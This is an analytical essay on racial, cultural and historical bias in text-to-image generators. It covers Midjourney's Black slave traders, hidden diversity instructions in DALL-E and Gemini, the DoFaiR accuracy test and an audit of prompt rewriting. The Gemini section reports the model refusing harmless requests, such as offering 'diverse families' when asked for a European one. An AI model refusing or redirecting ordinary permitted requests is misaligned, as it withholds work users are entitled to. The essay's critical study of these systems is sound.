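Suppose a training set contains a few portraits of Noongar elders from the south-west of Australia and several hundred photographs of festival dancers from the New Guinea highlands. If the captions label them all "indigenous" or "tribal", the model can't learn that the dancers' headdress belongs to only one of these peoples. It learns a single look for the shared word, based mostly on the more numerous festival pictures. The text encoder probably gives "First Nations", "Aboriginal" and "Indigenous" similar vectors, so a request for a First Nations man can produce an image of a man in the dancers' headdress.

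Other results fit this account. Ghosh and colleagues found feathered headgear in generated pictures of both Indigenous Americans and Indigenous Australians. Stasiuk and McMullan write that early versions of Midjourney produced what looked like African tribespeople for the prompt "Indigenous Australians". Both results suggest that the models had one general picture of an Indigenous person. They don't prove that missing labels caused it, because a model could also mix up two peoples whose pictures were well labelled if its training data included very few pictures of either.

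A feathered headdress can be accurate in a picture of a First Nations man from Australia. Torres Strait Islanders, who live between Australia and New Guinea, have one called the dhari, which appears on their flag. A viewer has to know which people the man belongs to before judging whether his headdress is an error, and "Indigenous Australian" doesn't specify that.

Stasiuk and McMullan cite a report in the *National Indigenous Times* about AI-generated pictures of "Indigenous Australians" in Adobe's stock library, some of which showed people with random body markings. Traditional markings have meanings in various First Nations cultures, so invented ones look convincing only to people who don't know those meanings. Critics told the newspaper that the pictures disregarded what the markings mean.

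Comparing prompts with and without the word "Indigenous" reveals another erasure. Ghosh and Caliskan found that "a person from Australia" produced images of light-skinned people, and Ghosh and colleagues found that adding "Indigenous" produced ornaments and rural settings, even for people at work. An Aboriginal woman in office clothes is therefore unlikely to appear in response to either prompt.

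### When a distinctive sign counts as a stereotype

Many people value the clothes that these studies count as evidence of bias. A family may wear traditional dress every day or want to be pictured in it, and a model that showed everyone in jeans would leave them out. Alsudais acknowledges that people from the same country are likely to disagree about how to depict that country.

Image generators can be repetitive even when the details they draw are accurate. *SoS* (2026), which compared prompts in different languages, found that one model drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish prompts, often in snowy forests. The trees are accurate, since forest covers most of Finland. Another model's pictures for Chinese prompts included 61.9% of the visual stereotypes about China listed in an existing dataset, while its pictures for Finnish prompts included none of those listed for Finland.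 Checking pictures against a list of known stereotypes can therefore miss an association that a model often repeats.

A stereotype is not always demeaning. In *Back to the Communities*, the Swiss participants called every picture of their own culture stereotypical but none demeaning, while Ugandan participants found 60% of theirs demeaning. The Swiss thought such stereotypes might help their country's tourism, and the Ugandans thought they might hurt theirs. This difference depends on what a symbol implies and who has used it before, not on how often it appears.

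The frequency of a garment in generated pictures of a group is informative only when compared with the share of real people from that group who wear it during the same activity. If the garment is much more common in the pictures than in real life, the model overuses it. If its frequency in the pictures stays about the same from activity to activity while real use changes, the model is treating the garment as a fixed trait of the group, which is what makes it a stereotype. For example, a robe might be common in Sudanese homes and almost unknown on Sudanese football pitches, so a model that drew it equally often in both would be stereotyping.

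None of these studies measured r for clothing. Ghosh and colleagues varied the activity but assumed that clothes ought to change with it. Alsudais partly avoided the problem by counting clothes that would be impractical for sport, since few people anywhere play football in a long robe or a suit. Official figures exist for race, and Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, compared generated people with United States census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones of the three models they tested, yet its pictures departed furthest from the census. Censuses don't record clothing, so researchers would need a sample of ordinary local photographs. They would have to choose these without searching for the name of the country, because such a search would return pictures of people in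 traditional costume.

Alvero and colleagues found that three automated measures rated White faces from 27 generators as more attractive than Black ones. This might only mean that the measures were biased towards White people, so the researchers also applied them to photographs of real people. On one measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. Bias in the measure can't easily explain the increase, since the same measure was used for both. A similar test for clothing would have the same person or program count traditional dress in generated pictures and local photographs of the same activity, for several countries.

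*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether image generators can avoid a stereotype when asked. It uses three prompts for each scene: one neutral, one that requests the stereotype and one that requests its opposite. On the neutral prompts, the model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of pictures and the opposite in 5%. Those figures overstate how common stereotypes are, because the researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image had already produced one. Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3 followed requests for the stereotype much more often than requests for its opposite, and the difference grew with the strength of the default. A headdress that appears when the user asked for a cap can't be explained by a vague prompt.

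## Wrong people in historical roles, and instructions to diversify

Image generators sometimes depict people in historical roles that their group never or rarely held. In 2023, Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens gave Midjourney 5.2 the prompt "British slave trader" 100 times. The traders were Black in 96 of the pictures, and most were men. The prompt "British slave owner" produced Black slave owners in 81 of 100 pictures.

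Their article for Africa Is a Country describes traders posing like chief executives, with chains that looked like both jewellery and restraints. The slave owners had richer surroundings, often with sexualised slaves in the background. Another prompt, "British Empire colonizes Africa", produced Black colonisers in uniform, on friendly terms with Africans in exaggerated dress, with a British flag and an elephant. In version 6.0, "King Leopold II of Belgium colonizes Congo" produced a Black Leopold.

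White people ran almost all of the British slave trade. African merchants sold captives to British ships, and some free people of colour in the Caribbean colonies owned slaves, so a single picture of a Black slave owner could be accurate. But a system that draws Black slave owners in four out of five pictures reverses the historical pattern. A hundred pictures per prompt is enough to rule out chance, although the article doesn't explain how the researchers judged race or handled doubtful cases.

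The researchers imagined a writer on the European exploitation of Africa who needed cheap illustrations and got pictures of Africans as the exploiters. They also expected people who blame Africans for slavery to enjoy the pictures. Midjourney blocked some prompts that only hinted at nudity, but it generated all of these pictures.

### Two explanations for the Black slave traders

One explanation is that models associate words with the images they usually caption. Most pictures with "slave" in the caption show Black people, often in chains, so the word makes a Black figure much more likely. "Trader" and "British" make other features more likely, such as a waistcoat or a confident pose. A model that handles nouns better than the relations between them may fail to distinguish a slave trader from a slave and may blend the two into one person. The chains that double as jewellery seem to be an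 example of this.

The other explanation is a diversity instruction, text added to a prompt to vary the race or gender of the people shown. If Midjourney quietly added "Black" or "African" to prompts that didn't mention race, some British slave traders would be shown as Black.

Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens did not separate these causes, but association explains their results better. If a diversity instruction had made the system pick one of five ancestries at random for each picture, about 20 of the 100 traders would have been Black, not 96. Association could also explain the pictures of the colonisers, since the words "Africa" and "Congo" probably make Black figures more likely, much as "slave" does. Both causes may still have contributed. A vague instruction to be "diverse" might have made the system less likely to default to white figures, and the word "slave" might then have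 determined which race it showed instead.

Little is known about what Midjourney did to prompts at the time. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* compared Midjourney version 6 with two other generators in spring 2024. He could see prompts being rewritten only in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, but thought the others might be doing something similar. Midjourney did not answer his questions.

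A control prompt such as "British wool trader" would help settle the matter. A diversity instruction that applies whenever a prompt leaves race open should affect that prompt as much as "British slave trader". If the wool traders came out white and the slave traders Black, the word "slave" would be the cause.

### From DALL-E 2 to Gemini

OpenAI had used diversity instructions since July 2022, when it announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. The technique applied to prompts that described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender, and was meant to make the pictures reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. OpenAI was trying to fix a real problem. Researchers found that DALL-E 2 drew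 people who looked white and male 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO".

OpenAI did not explain the technique, but a user, Andy Baio, worked it out the same day. *A sign that spells* (Offert and Phan, 2024) recounts that Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The pictures showed people holding signs with words like "woman", "black" and "Asian", because the system had been adding these words to the end of some prompts.

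Later instructions were more elaborate. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a set that Derek Leben extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. It included a rule that the language model should give the people in a picture different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. Equal probability doesn't match the population of any country today, and it is a poor guide to who attended, for example, a treaty signing in 1840.

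These instructions also worked unevenly. When Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, asked DALL-E 3 for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt included the words "diverse group", but fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed one. When the request left out "a group of", the rewritten prompt had no reference to diversity. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed a young white man.

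Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting its pictures of Black and Asian German soldiers from 1943, Vikings and popes of various races, and American founding fathers who were not white. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan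 called the resulting pictures "embarrassing and wrong".

The post is the best evidence of what happened, since only Google could see inside the system, but it leaves out what the tuning consisted of, how many pictures were wrong, and why testing before the launch missed errors as obvious as those in pictures of the founding fathers. Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, thinks Google probably added words to prompts, as OpenAI had, but notes that nobody outside the company knows for certain.

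Gemini's errors had a different pattern from those of Midjourney, whose traders were nearly all of one race. When one user asked Gemini for the King of England, it returned a middle-aged white man, an illustration of King Charles, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. This is the mix one would expect from an instruction to diversify.

Like Google's image generator, Meta's Imagine drew people of colour as popes and founding fathers in a test by the news site Axios, The Decoder reported. It did so from prompts as simple as "founding fathers".

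### What the critics said

Many conservatives saw the pictures as evidence of an agenda. According to Phan, commentators accused Google of rewriting history and discriminating against white people, and Elon Musk called the programming behind the pictures "anti-civilisational". The Fox Business article *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described Gemini as often downplaying or ignoring white people.

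The refusals did much to make this charge persuasive. Joanne Jacobs, who writes about education, relays a report that Gemini would draw an Asian family but, when asked for a European one, offered "diverse families" instead. Random errors would not favour one group like this. Jacobs also argues that pupils who saw Black, Asian, Native American and female founding fathers would wonder what all the talk of oppression was about.

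Critics on the left also thought the pictures were wrong, but blamed a superficial fix. Phan describes adding words to prompts as a brittle fix for models trained on a visual culture that favours white people. She sees the talk of a conspiracy as "paranoid whiteness", a search for proof that white people are under threat, and thinks it drew attention away from the treatment of racialised workers in AI companies. Offert and Phan similarly complained that OpenAI had changed users' prompts to DALL-E 2 but not the model itself. Alenichev, Kingori and Peeters Grietens compared the Black Vikings that had caused outrage with their own pictures of Black slave traders, and argued that neither was a mere glitch.

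Google's explanation supports part of each side's argument. The company deliberately pushed Gemini to vary the race of the people it drew, and white people disappeared from roles they had held. But a rule written for requests like "football players" or "someone walking a dog" would also produce Black soldiers in the German army of 1943, even if no one wanted to falsify the war. Raghavan denied that Google wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any group. No one has published a count of refusals by race, so the reported cases can't show how unevenly Gemini refused requests.

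Jacobs's point about pupils is close to what troubled the researchers who tested Midjourney. Images of founding fathers of every race, or of a Black slave trader, show people who suffered under an institution as if they ran it. The first obscures that the new republic kept most people out of power and many of them in slavery, and the second obscures who profited from the slave trade.

### Measuring the cost of a diversity instruction

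The Gemini pictures were only those that users had found striking enough to post. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test called DoFaiR to measure how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy. They tested DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but could not include Gemini because Google had switched off its generation of pictures of people.

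DoFaiR has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each one lists a historical event, a class of people who took part, the racial or gender group that made up most of them, and all the groups present. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o proposed the events and classes of participants. A program then searched Wikipedia for passages about who the participants were, and GPT-4o used those passages to identify the groups.

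Two volunteers checked only 130 of the entries, which Wan and colleagues call "meticulously fact-checked". Of the race entries they checked, 92% named the right main group and 93% listed the right groups overall. If the rest are similar, roughly one race entry in thirteen is wrong, and pictures scored against it are judged by a wrong answer.

For each entry, the researchers asked the image generator for "faces of the representative people" in that role at that event. A program called FairFace found the faces and sorted each into one of seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino. The researchers then compared the result with the entry, using these formulas:

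accuracy = groups marked correctly ÷ 7

diversity divergence = (groups in the picture − groups in the entry) ÷ 7

Wan and colleagues calculate one accuracy score for which group is the largest and another for which groups are present. A group counts as correct if it is correctly shown or correctly left out. A divergence above zero means the picture shows more groups than took part.

Take the delegates who signed the United States Constitution in 1787, all of them white, and three possible pictures with five faces each.

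| Faces in the picture | Accuracy, largest group | Accuracy, groups present | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five White | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two White, one Black, one East Asian, one Indian | 100% | 57% | +43% |
| Five Black | 71% | 71% | 0% |

In the mixed picture, White people are still the largest group, so the first score is perfect even though most of the faces are wrong. The picture includes three groups that should be absent, so four of the seven groups are correct. The picture of five Black signers has five of the seven groups correct, because its only errors are leaving out White people and adding Black people. Its divergence is zero because the picture and the entry each have one group.

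The bottom row shows the Midjourney error. If the entry for British slave traders listed only white people, DoFaiR would give a picture of five Black traders a higher score for the groups present (71%) than a picture of two white traders beside three people from three other groups (57%). The test suits the kind of mistake Gemini made, but its percentages overstate accuracy, because a picture with every face wrong can still score 71%.

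Without any added instruction, DALL-E 3 was 77.4% accurate on the largest racial group and 64.9% accurate on which groups were present. Its divergence was 19.0%, or about 1.3 groups too many per picture. Wan and colleagues then tested two instructions from earlier research. Adding "from diverse racial groups" lowered accuracy to 72.3% and 56.6% and raised divergence to 28.4%. The other instruction, a reminder that people of any race or skin colour can hold the role, lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, to 72.2% and 56.4%, and raised divergence to 31.0%, or about 2.2 extra groups per picture.

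The instructions made DALL-E 3's pictures more racially diverse in 54.7% of cases, and in 63.8% of those the pictures also became less accurate, which amounts to about a third of all the race entries. In the rest, the instructions either added no diversity or added it without reducing accuracy, for example where people of several races had taken part.

DALL-E 3 was often wrong even without an added instruction to diversify. Some of these errors may come from OpenAI's own rewriting of prompts. Kayser-Bril found that DALL-E 3 turned a prompt about a German politician having dinner with staff into a description of a white man dining with four non-white colleagues, each of a different ethnicity. Wan and colleagues used DALL-E 3 with its default settings, so the prompts for their "before" pictures may already have included hidden requests for diversity. But Stable Diffusion, which they ran without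 a rewriter, scored about the same for the groups present (63.7%), so the rewriting is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

FairFace probably explains some of the extra groups. If it mistakes one tanned white signer for a Latino man, DoFaiR counts a group that isn't in the picture. FairFace also has no category for Indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia or the Pacific, so it would have to put a correctly drawn Māori chief at the signing of the Treaty of Waitangi in another category. DoFaiR is therefore least reliable for the colonial encounters where it matters most who appears.

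One row of the gender results is unusable because it is almost certainly a copying error. The four scores for DALL-E 3 with the "diverse" instruction are identical, to two decimal places, to those for Stable Diffusion with the same instruction. The error affects the paper's headline figure. Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased divergence by an average of 181.66%, which matches the average of DALL-E 3's four increases, two for race and two for gender, including the duplicated row. The gender increases are about 300% each, mainly because the starting value was only 5.2%. The average increase for race alone is 57%, which is still substantial and doesn't depend on the duplicated row.

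### Giving the model the facts first

Wan and colleagues also tried to remove the errors while keeping the diversity instruction. In their method, fact-augmented intervention, a language model first works out who took part in the event and turns this into guidance about race or gender. The guidance and the diversity instruction then both go into DALL-E 3's prompt. For the signers of the Constitution, the guidance would be that they were all white men.

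The facts can come from the language model's training or from Wikipedia passages it retrieves. The researchers compared both versions with telling a language model to think step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, the model could establish that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to include women, because the instruction had asked for diversity.

These are the race scores for DALL-E 3, averaged over the two diversity instructions.

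| What DALL-E 3 received | Accuracy, largest group | Accuracy, groups present | Diversity divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | +19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2% | 56.5% | +29.7% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 63.9% | +22.3% |
| Instruction and remembered facts | 78.6% | 63.5% | +24.1% |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 79.6% | 69.0% | +14.7% |

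DALL-E 3 did better with facts from Wikipedia than with no instruction. Its scores were also higher than with the instruction alone, by 12.5 percentage points for the groups present and 7.4 for the largest group. Wan and colleagues report these gains as 22% and 10%, relative to the lower starting scores. Remembered facts did no better on race than step-by-step reasoning, so the extra benefit seems to come from looking facts up.

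The gain is probably smaller outside this test. The method searches Wikipedia with the same kinds of queries that the researchers used to write DoFaiR's answers, and GPT-4o interprets the passages in both cases. If Wikipedia is wrong or GPT-4o misreads it, the picture and the answer will tend to share the mistake, so the picture will count as correct. A fairer test would use answers that historians wrote from other sources.

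The researchers tested the method only on DALL-E 3, because in early trials the longer prompts made Stable Diffusion produce meaningless pictures. *FAGER* (2026) describes a later approach that checks the finished picture instead. It builds a list of verified facts about the subject, turns them into questions, and uses the answers to edit or redraw whatever is wrong.

### What newer systems do

OpenAI's tests suggest that an image generator can become more varied and more accurate about history at the same time. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports how often the people pictured had the expected traits when a prompt described a historically uniform group, such as "The founding fathers". DALL-E 3 scored 92%, and its successor, GPT-4o's image generator, scored 97%. For open prompts about individuals, such as "a doctor", the share of white people fell from 90% to 67% between the two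 models.

DALL-E 3's 92% is far above its DoFaiR scores. The two tests score pictures differently. The founding fathers are also among the most familiar groups in American history, while many of DoFaiR's roles are obscure. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts it used or whether any concerned slavery or colonial rule.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine models for both kinds of failure, using 60 prompts and making 100 pictures for each. Some prompts, such as "farmer", left race and gender open. Others, such as "pope", "conquistador" and "colonial governor of Cameroon", fixed one of them. Most models seldom changed a trait that the prompt had fixed, but they drew too narrow a range of people when it was open. Adobe's Firefly drew the widest range for open prompts but was also the most likely to vary fixed traits. Popular AI quotes a user who complained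 in September 2025 that Firefly mixed races in historical illustrations even when told not to.

Friedrich and colleagues then compared ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Randomly changing race and gender put the wrong people in historical roles, as Gemini had. The best method used a language model to decide which traits a role left open and add only those to the prompt. It produced more varied and more accurate images than plain Stable Diffusion or Firefly, so diversity does not have to reduce historical accuracy. However, the labels came from another AI model, which sorted everyone into four racial categories, and the 60 prompts can't cover much of the past.

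By 2026 the leading systems had something like fact-augmented intervention built in. OpenAI's thinking mode can search the web before it draws, and Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* says the model uses Gemini's reasoning and knowledge of the world. Such systems should have no trouble depicting the founding fathers accurately. But no published test seems to have repeated the prompts "British slave trader" or "British slave owner" on any of them. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 cover matters such as violence, hate and sexual content but give no results for historical accuracy or race.

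The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns modern jobs. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 usually drew teams of software engineers with a mix of skin tones, but showed less variety when the prompt asked for one engineer. If the same pattern holds for historical images, prompts for a group of planters or colonial officials are more likely to produce historically inaccurate skin tones than prompts for just one. A model that has accurate information about the period may well not follow this pattern.

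Image generators also still tend to draw white people by default. Mucher and colleagues found that Imagen 4 Fast, a quicker version of Google's model, drew too few Black people for every prompt where their share in census figures was above 5%. The gaps were largest for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. This default can put white people in roles that Black people held. In 2025, the Milwaukee Independent described 48 attempts to get an AI system to portray Gillespie, a Black civil rights pioneer. Despite detailed descriptions and repeated corrections, the pictures showed a white man or someone whose race was unclear.

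Telling a current system to avoid stereotypes can create a new one. In Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (2026), a user asked ChatGPT for pictures of people in 11 occupations, each in a new chat. Nine of the people were white. When the user added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, all 11 were women, and nine had racially ambiguous features. One picture per prompt is too few to measure how often this happens. A plausible cause is that each chat starts afresh, so the model can't balance one picture against the others and may give the same safe answer every time.

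Removing diversity instructions would not necessarily stop Midjourney from depicting slave traders as Black. If the word "slave" caused the error, the same error could occur in a system that has never had a diversity instruction. Testing this by repeating the two prompts on a current model, with "British wool trader" as a control, would take 300 pictures.

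## How hidden prompt rewriting and refusals change the picture

Rewriters also add scenery, clothes and objects. In January 2025, DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. For "a person doing sports in Egypt", it described a runner on the bank of the Nile, with the pyramids in the background. An image generator that follows such text will draw a stereotype, and anyone who sees only the picture will probably blame the generator.

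Urman and colleagues collected these examples for WORLDVIEW, their audit of prompt revision, published in September 2026.

### How the audit worked

The researchers wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday life, such as "a living room" and "a family", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including housing, politics, religion, policing and immigration. They submitted each prompt once in English with no country named. They also translated each prompt and added a place, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian, and native speakers checked the translations. The audit covers 15 languages and 31 pairings of a language with a place, for a total of 280 + (280 × 31) = 8,960 prompts. French, for example, is paired with France, Switzerland, Cameroon and Morocco.

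The audit covers three systems that let developers see the rewritten prompts: OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5, and Google's Imagen 4. The researchers had planned to include a system from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but that system stopped returning the rewritten prompts around March 2026. They tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025 and the other two in March and April 2026. Developers can choose which language model rewrites prompts for GPT-Image-1.5, and the researchers chose a small one, GPT-5.4-nano, to save money. ChatGPT users may therefore get different rewrites.

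### Distance from the default

The audit's measure of contextual markedness shows how much a rewrite changes when the prompt names a place. A program converts two rewrites of the same prompt into vectors, v₀ for the version without a place and v₁ for the version with one. The score is

markedness = 1 − cos(v₀, v₁)

The score is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and rises as the meanings move apart. The researchers averaged the scores over all the prompts for each pairing.

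The United States had the lowest score on all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47 on DALL-E 3. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high. The length of the rewrites explained almost none of the variation.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Saudi Arabia should differ from one with no stated location. The measure also mixes the effects of place and language. The American and British prompts stayed in English, while the Finnish ones were translated, which can change the wording and so add some distance. Language can't explain the whole ranking, though, because the German prompts were also translated and still scored low.

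A low score for the United States means only that naming it changed the rewrites less than naming other countries did. The default is not necessarily a typical American scene. DALL-E 3's rewrite of "a family" described an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children having a picnic in a park, which looks like the result of a diversity instruction.

### The same few words for every subject

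Markedness can't distinguish a rewrite full of apt local detail from one that repeats a cliché. The researchers therefore built a cultural flattening score from the words that the rewriter had added. They removed common words and the names of countries, cities and landmarks, then scored the remaining words with TF-IDF, a standard formula from search engines. A word scores high if the rewriter adds it often for one pairing and rarely for the others. The flattening score has two parts:

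prevalence = added words with a high TF-IDF score ÷ all the different words added

spread = prompts that gained at least one of the ten highest-scoring words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

A TF-IDF score counts as high here if it is above the 75th percentile for that system. Suppose a fifth of the words added for a country pass this threshold, and at least one of the top ten appears in nine prompts out of ten. Prevalence is then 0.20 and spread is 0.90, so the flattening score is (0.20 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

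Urman and colleagues say they chose this ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, over the geometric mean to penalise scores with one high part and one low part. But the geometric mean, the square root of the two parts multiplied together, penalises such scores more. In the example, it would be √(0.20 × 0.90), or about 0.42.

The choice of average could affect the ranking. A second country with a prevalence of 0.45 and a spread of 0.55 would score 0.50 on either average, ranking below the first country on the arithmetic mean and above it on the geometric mean. The ranking stayed broadly similar when the researchers tested other thresholds and other numbers of top words, but they did not report testing the other average.

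The Swiss and Nordic pairings scored highest. Finland with prompts in Swedish reached 0.55 on GPT-Image, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 on every system with prompts in German, French and Italian. These pairings closely resemble the worked example because only 15–22% of their added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten appeared in 77–96% of prompts. "Snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts about advertising and politics as well as holidays. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

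Spread is probably the more informative part. If a rewriter adds snow or a chalet to nine out of ten prompts about a country, it has flattened that country in the ordinary sense, even if the rest of its vocabulary is varied. A geometric mean would partly hide this, so the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice, though for a different reason than the one the paper gives.

### Pyramids, colonial courtyards and a doubtful loincloth

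To see whether the repeated words were also stereotypes, the researchers read the 20 most distinctive ones for each pairing. "Pyramid" came first for Egypt on all three systems, and "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph" were also prominent. Urman and colleagues conclude that the rewriters reduce modern Egypt to the time of the pharaohs. The pyramids behind the runner fit that conclusion, but the lists also include things from later periods. Imagen's top ten for Egypt included koshary, a popular street food, and mashrabiya, the carved wooden screens of Islamic architecture.

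The word "colonial" is among the ten most distinctive words for Mexico in the rewritten prompts of all three systems, alongside sombreros, tacos and cut-paper banners. It probably usually describes buildings and courtyards, as it does in travel writing. Rewriting adds a reference to Spanish rule as decoration to prompts about everyday life in modern Mexico.

The word "loincloth" in GPT-Image's list for Cameroon may be a translation error rather than a colonial stereotype. GPT-Image often rewrote prompts in their original language, and the researchers then machine-translated the rewrites into English. In Cameroonian French, a *pagne* is a length of printed cloth that people wrap or sew into clothes, but dictionaries also translate the word as "loincloth". The same list includes "wax", the usual name for this kind of print. If *pagne* was mistranslated, the image generator received a description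 of ordinary clothing, and the loincloth appeared only in the researchers' data.

Alsudais found evidence that prompt revision contributes to stereotyping before Urman and colleagues called it a previously undocumented source. In the study of 206 nationalities, DALL-E 3's rewriter had added the word "traditional" to 50.3% of the prompts that led to pictures of traditional dress and to 16.6% of the others. For example, it rewrote a request for a Saudi couple cooking as a description of a couple in traditional Saudi attire making a traditional Saudi dish.

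The difference between 50.3% and 16.6% probably overstates the effect of the word. The word appeared in 88% of the rewrites about cooking but only 1% of those about working on a laptop. People cooking at home may be more likely to appear in traditional dress anyway, and in some rewrites the word may have described only the food. Alsudais's figures show a correlation between the word and the clothes but don't establish that the word caused them.

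### Does the rewriting cause the stereotypes?

The audit also found that pictures tended to move further from the default when the rewrites did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.50 for Imagen and a little under 0.3 for each OpenAI model. But the rewrites may not have caused the difference, since an image generator might put a pyramid in any picture of Egypt regardless of the rewrite.

To separate the two, Urman and colleagues used two image generators with no built-in rewriter, SDXL Lightning (a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) and Flux-2-Dev. They gave each generator the original prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, then GPT-Image's rewrites of those prompts, and kept every other setting the same. Another model described each picture, and the researchers counted how often particular words appeared in the descriptions.

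| Country | Word in the description | Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | Flux | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia | desert | Flux | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| India | kurta (a loose shirt) | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India | unpaved | SDXL | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| United States | suburban | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |

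This is good evidence that the rewriting caused the change. The same generator made both sets of pictures, so its biases affected both, and only the text differed. The rewrites were longer than the originals, and a longer prompt may produce a more detailed picture, but extra length alone would not add a Union Jack. The model that described the pictures could also have biases, such as calling any dry field a desert. The researchers read 150 of its descriptions of pictures from the commercial systems and found no invented cultural details.

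With Flux, rewriting moved the pictures of the United States furthest from the default and those of India least. With SDXL, the change in markedness for India was too small to rule out chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rewriting affects non-Western countries most. Both generators already included stereotypical Indian markers such as bindis, dhotis and curry when given the original prompts, and the rewriter added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

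Average flattening scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. These figures are hard to interpret because some individual scores are above 1, including 1.29 for the United Kingdom. The audit's formula can't give a score above 1, since each part is a share of a whole. The researchers must have scaled these scores differently, so the word counts are safer evidence.

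The experiment covers four countries and one rewriter. The researchers wrote all the prompts in English because a prompt's language can change the picture even without rewriting. A case study of Switzerland then separated the two effects. SDXL and Flux generated the same 280 scenes from prompts in German, French or Italian, from English prompts ending "in Switzerland", and from GPT-Image's rewrites of those English prompts. Changing the language introduced miscellaneous words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while rewriting introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen", although lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria.

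The Swiss results support the causal claim for one more country. For Egypt, Mexico and the other countries, the audit shows that the rewriters added stereotyped words, but not how much those words changed the pictures. On average, in the three commercial systems, only a third to just under half of the words most distinctive of a country's pictures were also among those most distinctive of its rewrites. The rest may have come from the image generators.

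### When there is no rewritten prompt to read

Some newer image generators use a language model to encode the prompt, so assumptions can enter without any rewritten text that a researcher could read. Park, An and colleagues (*Aligned but Stereotypical?*, 2025) compared four of these generators with four that use older text encoders. They gave each generator 1,024 prompts, mostly about people in different occupations, and made ten pictures per prompt. The generators that use language models followed the prompts more closely but drew a narrower range of people.

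The two groups differ in other ways, such as their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model. Park and colleagues tested that effect by removing the system prompt, a standing instruction to the language model on how to interpret requests. Without it, the encoded prompts had weaker associations with gender. The researchers also converted the encoded prompts back into text. The people described in that text matched those in the pictures on characteristics such as gender 64% of the time. An instruction with no reference to a group can apparently still affect who appears in the pictures.

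Rewriting can also make pictures less stereotyped. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested 14 prompts about jobs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, generating a set of four pictures for each. With the original prompts, eight sets had no women and four had no men. When Anthropic's Claude rewrote the prompts to counter bias, every set included the gender that was usually missing. With rewrites by Meta's Llama, seven sets still lacked that gender. The effect of rewriting therefore depends on both the instructions and the model doing the rewriting.

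### What the audit can't show about colonial history

The audit's markedness scores partly fit a colonial ranking, with the United States as the norm and formerly colonised countries as the most stereotyped. The flattening scores do not fit this ranking, because the rewriters flattened Switzerland, Finland and Sweden, all rich European countries, more than Egypt or Cameroon.

Part of this result may come from the researchers' choice of which words to remove. They took out the names of countries and cities but kept regional labels such as "Nordic" and "Scandinavian", because a rewriter's choice of label can be revealing. Adding "Finnish" to a prompt about Finland therefore had no effect on the score, while adding "Nordic" could raise it. "Nordic" was among the ten most distinctive words for Finland on all three systems. But those top-ten lists also included snow, pine and birch, so the label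 can't account for all of the flattening.

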